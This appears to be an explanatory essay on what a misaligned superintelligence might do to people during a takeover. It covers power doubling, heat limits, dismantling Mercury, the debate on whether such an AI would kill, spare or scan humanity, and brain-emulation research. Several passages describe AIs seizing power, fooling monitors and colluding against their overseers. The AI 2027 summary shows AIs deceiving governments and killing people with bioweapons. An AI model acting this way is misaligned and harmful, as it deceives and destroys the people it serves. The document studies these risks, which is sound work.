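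Binder's study of power supply comes closer to an engineering estimate. A power system can't double in less time than it takes to generate the energy used to build it. Today's solar panels take about a year, largely because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for decades. Binder instead designed a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll across the ground, staple down and replace after a year. With iron-air batteries for the night and a thousand kilometres of power lines, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. After including the energy needed to build the factories, and the delays in building them and moving materials, he estimated that the shortest doubling time was between ten days and a month.

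This is an upper limit on growth in one sector, and Binder suspects that robots and chips would slow growth in the rest of the economy because their supply chains are much longer. Many of his inputs are guesses about equipment that doesn't exist. He used the language model Claude to help design the system and to work out the lightest factories that could make its parts.

Someone who posted Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on a discussion forum objected that Binder's analyses establish that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, and robot production is starting from a modest base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts its average doubling time at about three years, and finds that a shortage of precision gears currently limits output of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year.

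Still, even the slower estimates leave little time. By Binder's figures, covering all the world's land with his panels would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, some 330 times present energy use. A system as large as today's would reach that in between eight and nine doublings. The last forests and fields would be gone within nine years at one doubling a year, or within five months at one every 16 days. Shortages might slow the expansion, because the design would exhaust known tin reserves at about a twelfth of full coverage, and full coverage would need more than three times the copper in the world's identified resources. An AI would then have to find substitutes or mine poorer rock, but it would already have taken a large part of the land.

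### The heat limit

Covering the ground with solar panels adds little heat to the planet, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Fusion and fission reactors and power beamed from space do add heat, and the Earth can get rid of it only by becoming warmer and radiating more.

The power the Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so 1% more heat raises the temperature by about a quarter of 1%. The Earth's surface averages 288 K, so waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would warm it by about 0.7 K. Waste heat equal to 10% of that sunlight would warm it by about 7 K, and 100% would raise the average surface temperature to nearly 70°C. These figures leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would probably increase the warming.

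The 1% level is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 67 times present energy use. Energy use would reach that level in about six doublings and the 70°C level in fewer than thirteen. If it doubled every year, the Earth would go from mild extra warming to being too hot for people to live on in about seven years, unless the AI limited its power use or moved elsewhere.

The heat limit also makes the Earth a poor site for very large computers. If each operation used a million times Landauer's bound, 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts would run about 4 × 10²⁹ operations a second, some 300 billion times fewer than a full Dyson swarm. If an AI used 1% of the Sun's output on the Earth's surface, the surface would have to reach about 19,000 K to radiate the heat away. That is more than three times as hot as the surface of the Sun, and far above the temperature at which the computers and the rock under them would boil.

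So an AI that wanted computing power on this scale would have to build most of its computers in space. That might reduce the harm to the Earth, but the computers would still need sunlight.

### Taking Mercury apart

In 2013, Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong worked out how a civilisation could build a Dyson swarm from Mercury. Robots would mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun, where it would become mirrors. The mirrors would send power back to the mines, so more mirrors would mean faster mining. On their assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, and most of its mass would leave in the last four.

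Nearly all of the work of dismantling Mercury would happen late, and quickly, once the swarm is large enough to collect far more sunlight than falls on the planet. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The sunlight that falls on Mercury would take about 330,000 years to supply that much energy, while the Sun's whole output would supply it in 77 minutes.

If the AI had Mercury, it would not need people as building material. Mercury's material, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, would provide about 8 kilograms per square metre. That sphere would have some 80 million times the surface area of the Earth. All the human bodies in the world, spread equally thick, would cover an area the size of Costa Rica.

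It might still block their sunlight. Mercury orbits between the Earth and the Sun, so the share of sunlight the Earth loses would roughly equal the share of the sphere that the swarm covers. People would notice almost no change for the first 27 years. By year 28 the Sun would be a few per cent dimmer, and nearly all the remaining loss would come in the last two or three years. For example, a swarm that doubles every seven months covers only 3% of the sphere three years before it is complete. If the AI left no gap in the swarm, the Earth's surface would freeze within months, although the oceans would take centuries to freeze.

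The plan is a feasibility study. Its 31-year schedule starts only when the robots are ready, and it depends on generous assumptions about them. Epoch AI treats the plan as a rare check on whether the physics of such a project works, and complains that hardly anyone has asked how long a given kind of AI would take to develop the technology.

### The Earth's share of the sunlight

The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Its disc has an area of πR², where R is the Earth's radius, and by the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so the share is R²/4d², or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) treats the sunlight reaching a planet and the output of a star as successive levels of power that a civilisation might command, separated by a factor of about a billion.

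An AI collecting the Sun's energy with a swarm would lose only one part in 2.2 billion of it by sparing the Earth, if it could leave a hole just big enough for the Earth's light and move the hole as the Earth went round. A swarm with a fixed gap would have to leave a strip open all the way around, because the line from the Sun to the Earth sweeps through a full circle each year. Any given part of the strip would line up with the Earth for only a small part of the year. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ radians wide, and a strip of that width around the middle of a sphere covers half that number as a fraction of the surface, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The AI would therefore lose nearly 100,000 times as much energy as it would with a moving hole.

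Even that is too low, because it treats the Sun as a point. The Sun is much wider than the Earth, and light reaches us from every part of its disc. At Mercury's distance, a strip sized for a point source would be about 5,000 kilometres wide, but the light that reaches the Earth passes through a region about 850,000 kilometres wide. People would see only a thin slice of the Sun through the narrower strip and receive less than 1% of their usual light. A fixed gap wide enough to show the whole disc would take up about 0.7% of the sphere.

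An AI could reduce this loss by moving the gap. Once every 116 days, collectors at Mercury's distance would turn edge-on for about six hours, roughly as long as Mercury takes to cross the face of the Sun. At any moment, only about one part in 70,000 of the sphere would be open. Or the AI could close the swarm completely and light the Earth with lamps or mirrors, which would bring the loss back towards one part in 2.2 billion, plus whatever the equipment wastes.

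All these arrangements need upkeep because collectors drift and break. If the AI stopped steering them, they would eventually block Earth's light. There is a separate dispute about motives, over whether the AI would give up even one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light for people it barely cared about.

### The cost of delay

An AI that wanted to fill as much of the universe as possible would also have to consider time, because the accelerating expansion of space is moving distant galaxies out of reach. According to Ord, a signal leaving the Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach anything whose present distance is under 16.5 billion light years, a region that contains about 20 billion galaxies. Each year the region's radius shrinks by about one light year, which reduces its volume by about one part in 5 billion and puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach.

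Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second. But a delay of a million years would lose only 0.02% of the reachable universe, a delay of 100 million years about 2%, and a delay of about a billion years 20%. Ord therefore sees little reason to rush. If waiting a year made the spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or raised the chance of success by that much, the gain would make up for the loss.

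His figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and he notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model. They depend much less on the speed of the ships. A civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but it would lose almost the same proportion of it each year.

To such an AI, the Earth's material is worth less than the time it might take to process. The expansion of space carries thousands of stars out of reach every second, which amounts to an Earth's mass of matter about every billionth of a second. Dismantling the planet would therefore make sense if it brought the launch forward even slightly, but not if it delayed the launch.

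In the same way, we can estimate what the AI would lose by sparing people. Suppose launching the probes takes six hours of the Sun's output, the figure in the title of Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in Six Hours*. With a fixed gap of 0.7%, the launch would take nearly three minutes longer and the AI would lose several hundred thousand stars, or about one part in 10¹⁵ of what it could reach. If it waited a century so that everyone could move somewhere safe, it would lose about 300 galaxies, or one part in 50 million.

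## Would it kill people, leave them alone or scan them?

Sparing everyone on Earth would mean giving up just one part in 50 million of the reachable universe, but an AI would do so only if it had some reason to. AI-safety researchers have argued since 2023 about whether it would have one, mostly in online essays and the comments beneath them. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a forum post from September 2024, treated the question as still unresolved, and estimates since then have continued to differ widely.

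### An AI that doesn't care at all

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns about the dangers of superintelligence, considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Like the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, it would harvest living things as well as the Sun, and any it left alone would freeze once it had enclosed the Sun. It would also have to deal with the risk that people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a serious rival. Soares thinks that taking people apart would be easier than watching all of them for ever, especially if some tried to fool the monitors.

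People who doubt that a superintelligence would kill humans often point out that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares answers that nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's matter into something more useful. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and horses are still around because some people like them. A superintelligence could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that doesn't need to be paid.

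In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so large, as some people expect. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is about $77, which he won't necessarily give you just because he is rich.

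Yudkowsky later added that he wasn't accusing Arnault of never doing any good. Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but he would do it because he wanted the cookie, and his wealth would explain very little of the purchase. Giving $77 at a time to causes picked at random wouldn't help much either, because his money would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that.

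An AI that wanted people alive would hardly need a large solar system. A human body uses about 100 watts, so everyone together uses about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food from sunlight takes a good deal more. So the size of the solar system makes little difference, whether or not the AI wants people alive.

Yudkowsky also doubts we can count on getting an unambitious AI. He says that if OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

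### An AI that cares slightly

In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano said that Soares should use numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He thought keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, and that the energy from burning the biosphere would hardly matter. Because the AI would give up so little by sparing people, he argued, almost any preference it had about them, even a slight one for them to live or die, would decide their fate.

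A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would happily spend more than that on preserving the environment, not killing people they don't much care about, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Even Yudkowsky's larger fraction would be only about $45,000 a year for the whole human race.

Christiano knows of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would let us be confident it didn't care about us at all. Preferences seem to form messily, and an AI might easily end up with a few about the civilisation that built it. He could imagine putting the chance that it cares slightly as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

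Human behaviour is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would treat people, because it comes from one species with an unusual history of living in groups. How AIs are trained may be better evidence. Today's language models learn from human writing, and their developers then train them to be helpful. This makes them more likely to have some regard for people than an AI picked at random. Nobody knows whether that regard would last as an AI became a superintelligence.

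Soares partly agreed. He said his essay covered only a truly indifferent AI, and he found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he doubts such an AI would preserve the people who already exist. Humans who set out to protect a forest might also decide to end its animals' suffering or change the forest to suit their own taste, and an AI might similarly replace humanity with a version it preferred. Soares counts that as killing us. He thinks making a superintelligence care even slightly about actual people would be almost as hard as the whole problem of getting it to want what its developers intend.

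Christiano thinks billions of people could easily die in a takeover, in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power against human wishes. He puts the chance nearer to 50% than to 99%. He considers conflict between AIs the most likely cause. If all the AIs delayed expanding by a few days, they would collectively lose almost nothing, but one that got a few days ahead of its rivals might end up with a much larger share. A weak AI might also kill people because it had no other reliable way to control them.

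Christiano thinks security would take few of a powerful AI's resources. Another commenter pointed out that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. That seems to answer Soares's worry about a rival superintelligence, at least once the AI has enough robots to supply the guards.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of the people then alive would die in expectation, and that there was about a 25% chance of human extinction. The 50% figure is an average over outcomes ranging from hardly anyone dying to everyone dying, so it is not a prediction that half of humanity would survive.

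He considers three causes of death. Industrial expansion could make the Earth unlivable. The AIs could kill people to gain or keep power. Or they could have motives that concern people directly, such as wanting to alter them drastically.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
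| Securing the takeover* | no figure | 5% | 25% |
| Active motives | 8% | 4% | no figure |
| All causes together | no figure | 25% | 50% |

*\*If industrial expansion does not cause extinction.*

For industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else rewards them for it. He puts the chance that a small motive isn't enough at 20%, which leaves people with about a 70% chance of being safe from the expansion. He also gives a 30% chance that the motive is much larger, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources, and some chance that the AIs don't want to expand quickly. These two possibilities lower the risk to about 25%.

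A small motive to protect people could fail for several reasons. The AI might be impatient and count a month's delay as losing far more than a millionth of what it wanted. Several AIs might be racing one another, and any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or the AI might never get round to protecting them. People and organisations are bad at acting on extremely small priorities because every extra task takes some attention. Greenblatt thinks a superintelligence could have the same failing, but that this is unlikely.

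An AI might find it useful to kill many people during the takeover, for example by starting a pandemic. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could also kill many people. But killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies while it still needed them. Greenblatt therefore thinks this stage could kill most of humanity or almost nobody.

His definition of death includes changing a person into someone very different without their informed consent, and uploading a person who would object even after thinking it over. It excludes uploads that people choose or would accept on reflection. Extinction means that everyone is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

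All these percentages are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The result depends most on the 85% chance that the AIs would have such a motive. One commenter beneath the notes put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%, and attributed most of it to possible dealings with aliens. Using 15% in Greenblatt's calculation, with nothing else changed, raises the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people from about 25% to nearly 90%.

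Individual guesses have also changed a lot in a short time. A commenter on Soares's essay first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, lowered it to about a third after more thought, and later settled on perhaps 20%.

John Clark Levin admires Greenblatt's work but thinks an AI takeover would probably kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. He estimates that a takeover would kill around 89% of people on average. One of his reasons is that people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil. They would then either beat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die by accident while the rest survived, the AI would have to care about people just enough to avoid killing everyone but not enough to avoid killing most of them.

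Levin compares this with airliner accidents. He says about half of fatal accidents kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the people, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would do that. He admits the analogy is loose. His point about resistance is better, but it applies mainly to an AI that people could seriously threaten. If Christiano is right about the resources security would take, a superintelligence with full control could tolerate a good deal of resistance without needing to kill anyone.

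### Why scanning might save so little

Keeping people as data rather than as living bodies might save an AI only a tiny share of its resources. In his notes, Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. Keeping people alive in shelters on a ruined planet would take less than that, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth. In a later discussion, he said that uploads would take barely fewer resources than living people. He guessed that living people would take between the same amount and a thousand times as much, a small difference when both are such tiny shares of the total.

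His reason is that almost all the AI's losses would come from delay. Each year of delay would lose it one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, so a month would lose it one part in 60 billion. Upkeep would take far less. Greenblatt estimates that the AI could give people an entire star for ever by giving up much less than one part in 10²⁰. That is less than it would lose from a millisecond of delay.

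The slow part is finding eight billion people and moving them out of harm's way, which the AI has to do whether it shelters them or scans them. Greenblatt suggests that it could expand at full speed until it had enough factories to build shelters, pause while it filled them, and then continue. He expects the delay to be less than a year and probably less than a month.

We can check the figure of a trillionth for uploads in the same way. A delay of about two days would lose a trillionth of the reachable universe, so uploading would lose that little only if the AI could collect and scan everyone in two days. If collecting people takes a month whether or not they are scanned, both options lose about one part in 60 billion, and scanning saves almost nothing. The month is a guess, because it depends on robots and shelters that nobody has designed.

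The argument applies to a patient AI that has already secured its power and doesn't especially value the matter near the Earth. Such an AI would gain little by scanning people who preferred to keep their bodies, so even slight respect for their wishes might protect them. That respect might not protect anything else, though. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a very small motive could still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived on in shelters.

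An AI could also scan everyone and never run the scans. Greenblatt agrees that an upload nobody ever runs is effectively dead. But he expects that an AI with any motive to run uploads would run at least some, because doing so would take so few resources.

### A share of everything, or a fixed amount?

The main objection to Greenblatt's argument is that caring slightly about people is different from setting aside a small share of one's resources for them. A billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies, and an AI could find many other uses for them.

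Suppose an AI will give up a billionth of what it has for the sake of people. While it has only the Sun, a billionth of the Sun's output is more than twice the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Once it can reach 20 billion galaxies, a billionth is 20 galaxies, and a year's delay would lose it only three or four. In either case, the AI could spare people without giving up more than a billionth.

The AI might value each person at a fixed amount. In a commenter's example beneath Greenblatt's notes, killing one person loses the AI 1 point and using a star for its own purposes gains it 1,000, so eight billion people are worth 8 million stars. The expansion of space takes thousands of stars out of reach every second, which adds up to 8 million in less than an hour. This AI would therefore not wait a month while people moved into shelters, although the commenter thought that it would value people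 enough to slow down. It would kill them because the universe contains so many stars that it could use. If it could never leave the solar system, it would spare the same people, because it values them far more than the Sun.

The difference depends on how much the AI values each extra star. If it values every doubling of its resources equally, its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what it owns. Giving up a small fraction *f* then lowers its satisfaction by about *f*, whether it owns one star or 20 billion galaxies. If it values every star as much as the last, the loss is *f* times everything it owns, so a fixed concern for people matters less as its territory grows.

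Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means only the first kind, a willingness to spend something like a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. He accepts that an AI that values only the final arrangement of matter would spare no one. But people often have other motives, and he thinks that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

His critic doubts that this way of caring would come naturally to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that an AI with messy values, learned from human culture, might instead respect the boundaries of beings who already exist, even though it would have no wish to create humans if there weren't any. Greenblatt's 85% therefore depends on the AI having a particular kind of motive, and nobody can measure how likely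 training is to produce it.

Weak motives could also be dangerous. The AI might slightly want to make the Earth more beautiful or rid it of cancer, and getting rid of people could serve either aim. Greenblatt thinks the AI could usually pursue such projects and still keep people alive somewhere else, since that would take so few resources.

### Could someone pay for human survival?

An AI that cared nothing about people might still spare them if it got something in return. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) imagines an AI that wants zinc for its paperclips and must either buy it from people or steal it. Stealing leaves the AI best off if nobody punishes it, but trading leaves it better off than stealing and being punished.

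Thompson then takes away people's advantages one at a time. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, each AI has to limit its theft or lose its workers. If one AI controls everyone and is patient, it will take only part of what people produce each year, as a sensible dictator does, because taking everything would leave less to take later. If the AI has no long-term stake in people, they can threaten to produce only what they need to survive. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it has to pay people in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is also short-sighted.

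The model depends on the AI wanting what people produce and having no cheaper way to get it. In Yudkowsky's version of the Arnault example, people try to earn the $77 by selling Arnault an Oreo cookie. Even if the cookie is worth $77 to him, he won't pay that much when he can buy one elsewhere for less.

Economists may reply with David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and the less productive Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia can get the same meals with 25 hours of work and Sylvania with 45.

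But the calculation assumes that Sylvania goes on existing, and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia might do better by seizing Sylvania's land and working it with machines. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but for many owners that work was no longer worth the hay the horses ate. A patient superintelligence might tax people for a while, as Thompson expects, and then replace them as soon as robots could make better use of the same land. Its patience would give it more reason to replace them, because it would put more weight on the extra output in later years.

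Other powerful beings, rather than humans themselves, might offer an AI something in return for sparing people. Greenblatt expects that an AI would have some motive to spare people, and he attributes perhaps 60% of that expectation to such trade and 40% to the AI's own preferences, though he says he is unsure of the split.

In the simplest version, an AI spreading through space might keep records of the people it had killed, in case it met aliens who wanted to buy a copy. The aliens, who would have their own superintelligence, could then run the people in the records, perhaps in a kind of zoo. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity keeps living after a superintelligence arrives. They mostly expect the AI just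 to kill everyone, and they don't think the alien zoo would be a happy ending.

A stranger proposal uses acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other's decisions. Suppose a civilisation elsewhere has kept control of its AI and cares about species like ours. It could simulate AIs that believe they have just defeated their creators, and reward the ones that spare their creators. An AI that had really won would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations.

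An AI could have reason to spare people even if it thinks it is very unlikely to be in a simulation. Suppose sparing them would delay its expansion by a month, which would lose it one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. Suppose it also thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is in a simulation, where the reward for sparing them would be a thousandth of a universe. The expected reward is then one part in a billion, about 60 times the loss. The probability and the reward are invented for this example, and much smaller values would reverse the result.

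*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted on a mailing list in 2007. Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". Christiano thinks such arguments are quite strong when sparing humans would take so few resources. Soares objects that somebody still has to provide those resources, and that a generous civilisation would have too many other things to care about. It could reward AIs for building giant gold obelisks, for instance, and he sees no reason why saving humans would take priority over everything else. Greenblatt answers that a tiny fraction of civilisations would be enough if each contributed a reasonable amount. Neither has any evidence about how many such civilisations exist or what they want.

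Soares would count most of these routes as death. He finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he says people would already have died, because the AI would have destroyed their bodies. The buyers might run several copies of a person, alter a copy before running it, or wait billions of years to run the first one. Greenblatt would count some of the same people as survivors if they accepted being uploaded. So part of the gap between their forecasts comes from how they define survival, which depends on whether a scan preserves the person.

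An AI that expects to sell records of humans has no need to keep the originals alive, unless it thinks buyers will pay more for living people. Greenblatt believes that keeping people alive would cost the AI little extra, so a modest premium might be enough. But a buyer who wanted only information about humans would have no reason to pay that premium.

### Killing and scanning in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario in which an AI does both. It has two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company keeps using an AI that its safety researchers suspect of working against them. That AI designs a more powerful successor, which wins the US government's trust, and China's leading AI wins the trust of its government too. The two superintelligences then persuade both countries to replace them with a single system, Consensus-1, which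 is supposed to serve everyone but really serves the AIs. People cannot play one AI off against another, as Thompson hopes they might, because the AIs have already made a deal.

Consensus-1 waits until its robots and factories fill large special zones and much of the ocean before it builds in the areas where people live. Meanwhile, people enjoy cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. In 2030 it starts to expand into the human areas, and for about three months it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides that the remaining humans are too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone without symptoms, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones hunt down the few survivors, such as those in bunkers and submarines.

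Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies for future study or revival. By 2035 the AI has a memory bank with the genomes of all animals and plants, and brain scans where appropriate. It keeps nothing of humanity beyond these records, except some altered, human-like creatures that it breeds for its own satisfaction.

*AI 2027* presents this as one of many possible futures and gives no probability for the killing or the scanning. Its authors added in November 2025 that they don't know when human-level AI will arrive, and that 2027 had been only their most likely year. They wrote the AI in the story to have almost no concern for what people want, so its behaviour isn't evidence of whether a real one would care slightly.

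The scanning is a little odd if Greenblatt is right about what sheltering people would require. An AI that sends robots to reach billions of bodies has already accepted much of the delay that shelters would involve, although dead bodies are easier to collect than living people, who might flee. It must want the information in people's brains but not care about keeping them alive. Under Greenblatt's definition, these people are dead unless the AI later runs their scans and they accept the result, and the scans are still in storage when the story ends.

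## Could eight billion brains be scanned and run?

The brain scans at the end of *AI 2027* could become people again only if they held enough information and somebody knew how to turn it into a working mind. By 2026 researchers had mapped the wiring of a whole fly brain and about a millionth of a human one, but nobody had made a full working copy of any animal's brain.

An upload has to be an emulation, which produces the original brain's behaviour through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation, which only has to produce the right behaviour. A program that had learned to chat like the retired bus driver would be a simulation, even if his daughter couldn't tell the difference.

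### From a brain to a program

To scan a brain, technicians first preserve it with chemicals that hold its structure in place. They then cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. They need this much detail because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair.

Software then traces each neuron, or nerve cell, from slice to slice and marks its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. People correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the brain.

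A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects the next or how easily each one fires. Researchers have to infer both from the size and chemistry of the synapses and from recordings of living neurons. A computer can then calculate what every neuron does from moment to moment.

The model also needs a body and surroundings, or it would have nothing to see or move. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates that simulating a complete body would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a convincing world for all the senses several times that. Both are a tiny fraction of what the brain itself would need. The world wouldn't have to be perfect, since people often fail to notice when an object's length changes by 20%. Meals might be harder to get right, because taste also depends on smell and texture. A new upload might also need time to learn to use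 its body.

### How much detail would a copy need?

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from broad mental functions at level 1 to quantum physics at level 11. In an informal poll at their 2007 Oxford workshop, most of the experts thought an emulation would need detail between levels 4 and 6. Two thought the first emulations might need to go as deep as level 8 or 9.

The table multiplies the roadmap's figures for one brain by eight billion and compares the result with a Dyson swarm running at 1.3 × 10⁴¹ operations a second.

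| Level | What the model tracks | Storage per person (terabytes) | Operations a second per person | Operations a second for 8 billion people | Share of the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Neurons, their connections and their firing | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1 part in 16 trillion |
| 5 | Also electric currents and the channels that carry them | 10,000 | 10²² | 8 × 10³¹ | 1 part in 1.6 billion |
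| 6 | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part of a cell | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 8 × 10³⁴ | 1 part in 1.6 million |

Storage would be easy in theory. At level 4, the records of all eight billion people come to about 5 × 10²⁶ bits. Lloyd calculated that the atoms in 50 kilograms of matter, about the mass of one person, could hold that many. Storing the records on today's 30-terabyte hard drives would take about two trillion drives, which would weigh roughly four times as much as the people did.

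If each operation used a million times the energy of Landauer's bound, running a level-4 upload would take about 2,900 watts, while a living body uses 100. Running everyone would take 23 trillion watts, slightly more than the world uses now. At level 5, it would take more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI would use less of the Sun's output if it left the Earth its light than if it ran everyone as software. Greenblatt guessed that living people would take at least as many resources as uploads, but these figures make that doubtful above level 4. An AI could reduce the power needed by running people more slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, they would need a thousandth of the power, and if their surroundings slowed down too, they wouldn't notice.

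All these figures assume that each operation erases one bit. The roadmap counts floating-point operations, which handle numbers many bits long, so the real energy use could easily be a thousand times higher. Even then, eight billion people at level 6 would use only about one part in 1,600 of the swarm.

At level 9, which tracks where proteins sit inside each part of a cell, eight billion people would take about 6% of the swarm. At level 10, which tracks every molecule, one person would need nearly 80 swarms.

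Uploading depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that large, slow processes don't depend on the details of small, fast ones. Computers have it, so someone copying what a program does needs its ones and zeros but can ignore the individual electrons. In a turbulent river, by contrast, small eddies change the large ones. If brains are more like rivers, a copy at level 4 or 5 will not behave like the original. Nobody knows yet whether brains have scale separation, and estimates of their computing power reflect this uncertainty. Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world’s hardware into AI minds?*, found published figures from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second. The median was 10¹⁸, the same as the roadmap's level 4, and at that figure all the world's computers in 2016 could have run a few hundred people.

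### What the brain maps contain

The most complete map of a fairly complex brain comes from FlyWire, a project that traced about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses in an adult female fruit fly. People spent 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing. The map was made from electron microscope images, which show that a synapse exists and roughly how big it is, but not which receptors it has, so researchers have to estimate its strength. The images also don't show the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

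The neuroscientist Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned this map into a working model in 2024. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, the model has no neuromodulation beyond simple excitation and inhibition, no direct electrical links between neurons, no body, and none of the activity that real neurons show without stimulation. A single number sets the strength of every synapse in the model. Shiu's team chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons produced the right response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

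Even so, 91% of the 164 predictions they checked against experiments were correct. This is strong evidence that a lot can be learned about how a fly feeds and grooms itself from its wiring alone. It is much weaker evidence about memory, because all flies feed and groom, while an upload has to preserve what makes individuals different.

The MICrONS project measured activity as well as wiring. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a live mouse's visual cortex, for nearly 20 hours in total, and then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same region containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. This volume is only 0.2% of the brain, and by January 2025 people had corrected the tracings of only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals out of its neurons. The recordings took six to ten readings a second, too few to catch each time a neuron fires. The map also lacks most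 of the chemistry missing from FlyWire.

The largest human sample of this kind, taken from a patient during epilepsy surgery, is also about a cubic millimetre. Scanning it produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. The first release included only 104 fully corrected cells, and each took an expert over three and a half hours. At that pace, correcting all 86 billion neurons in one brain would take 150 million people working full-time for a year.

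### The fly upload of 2026

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly. Preserving Hope's blog post *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* describes the fly walking around a sandpit looking for banana and sometimes stopping to groom itself, while a cloud of dots beside it represents its brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation covered over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the claim attracted millions of views. Days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly a work in progress.

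Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with what her team called a digital sphinx. They connected a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train the link between the two. The fly walked even though the worm has only about 300 neurons and no legs, so a walking fly proves very little about the brain model behind it.

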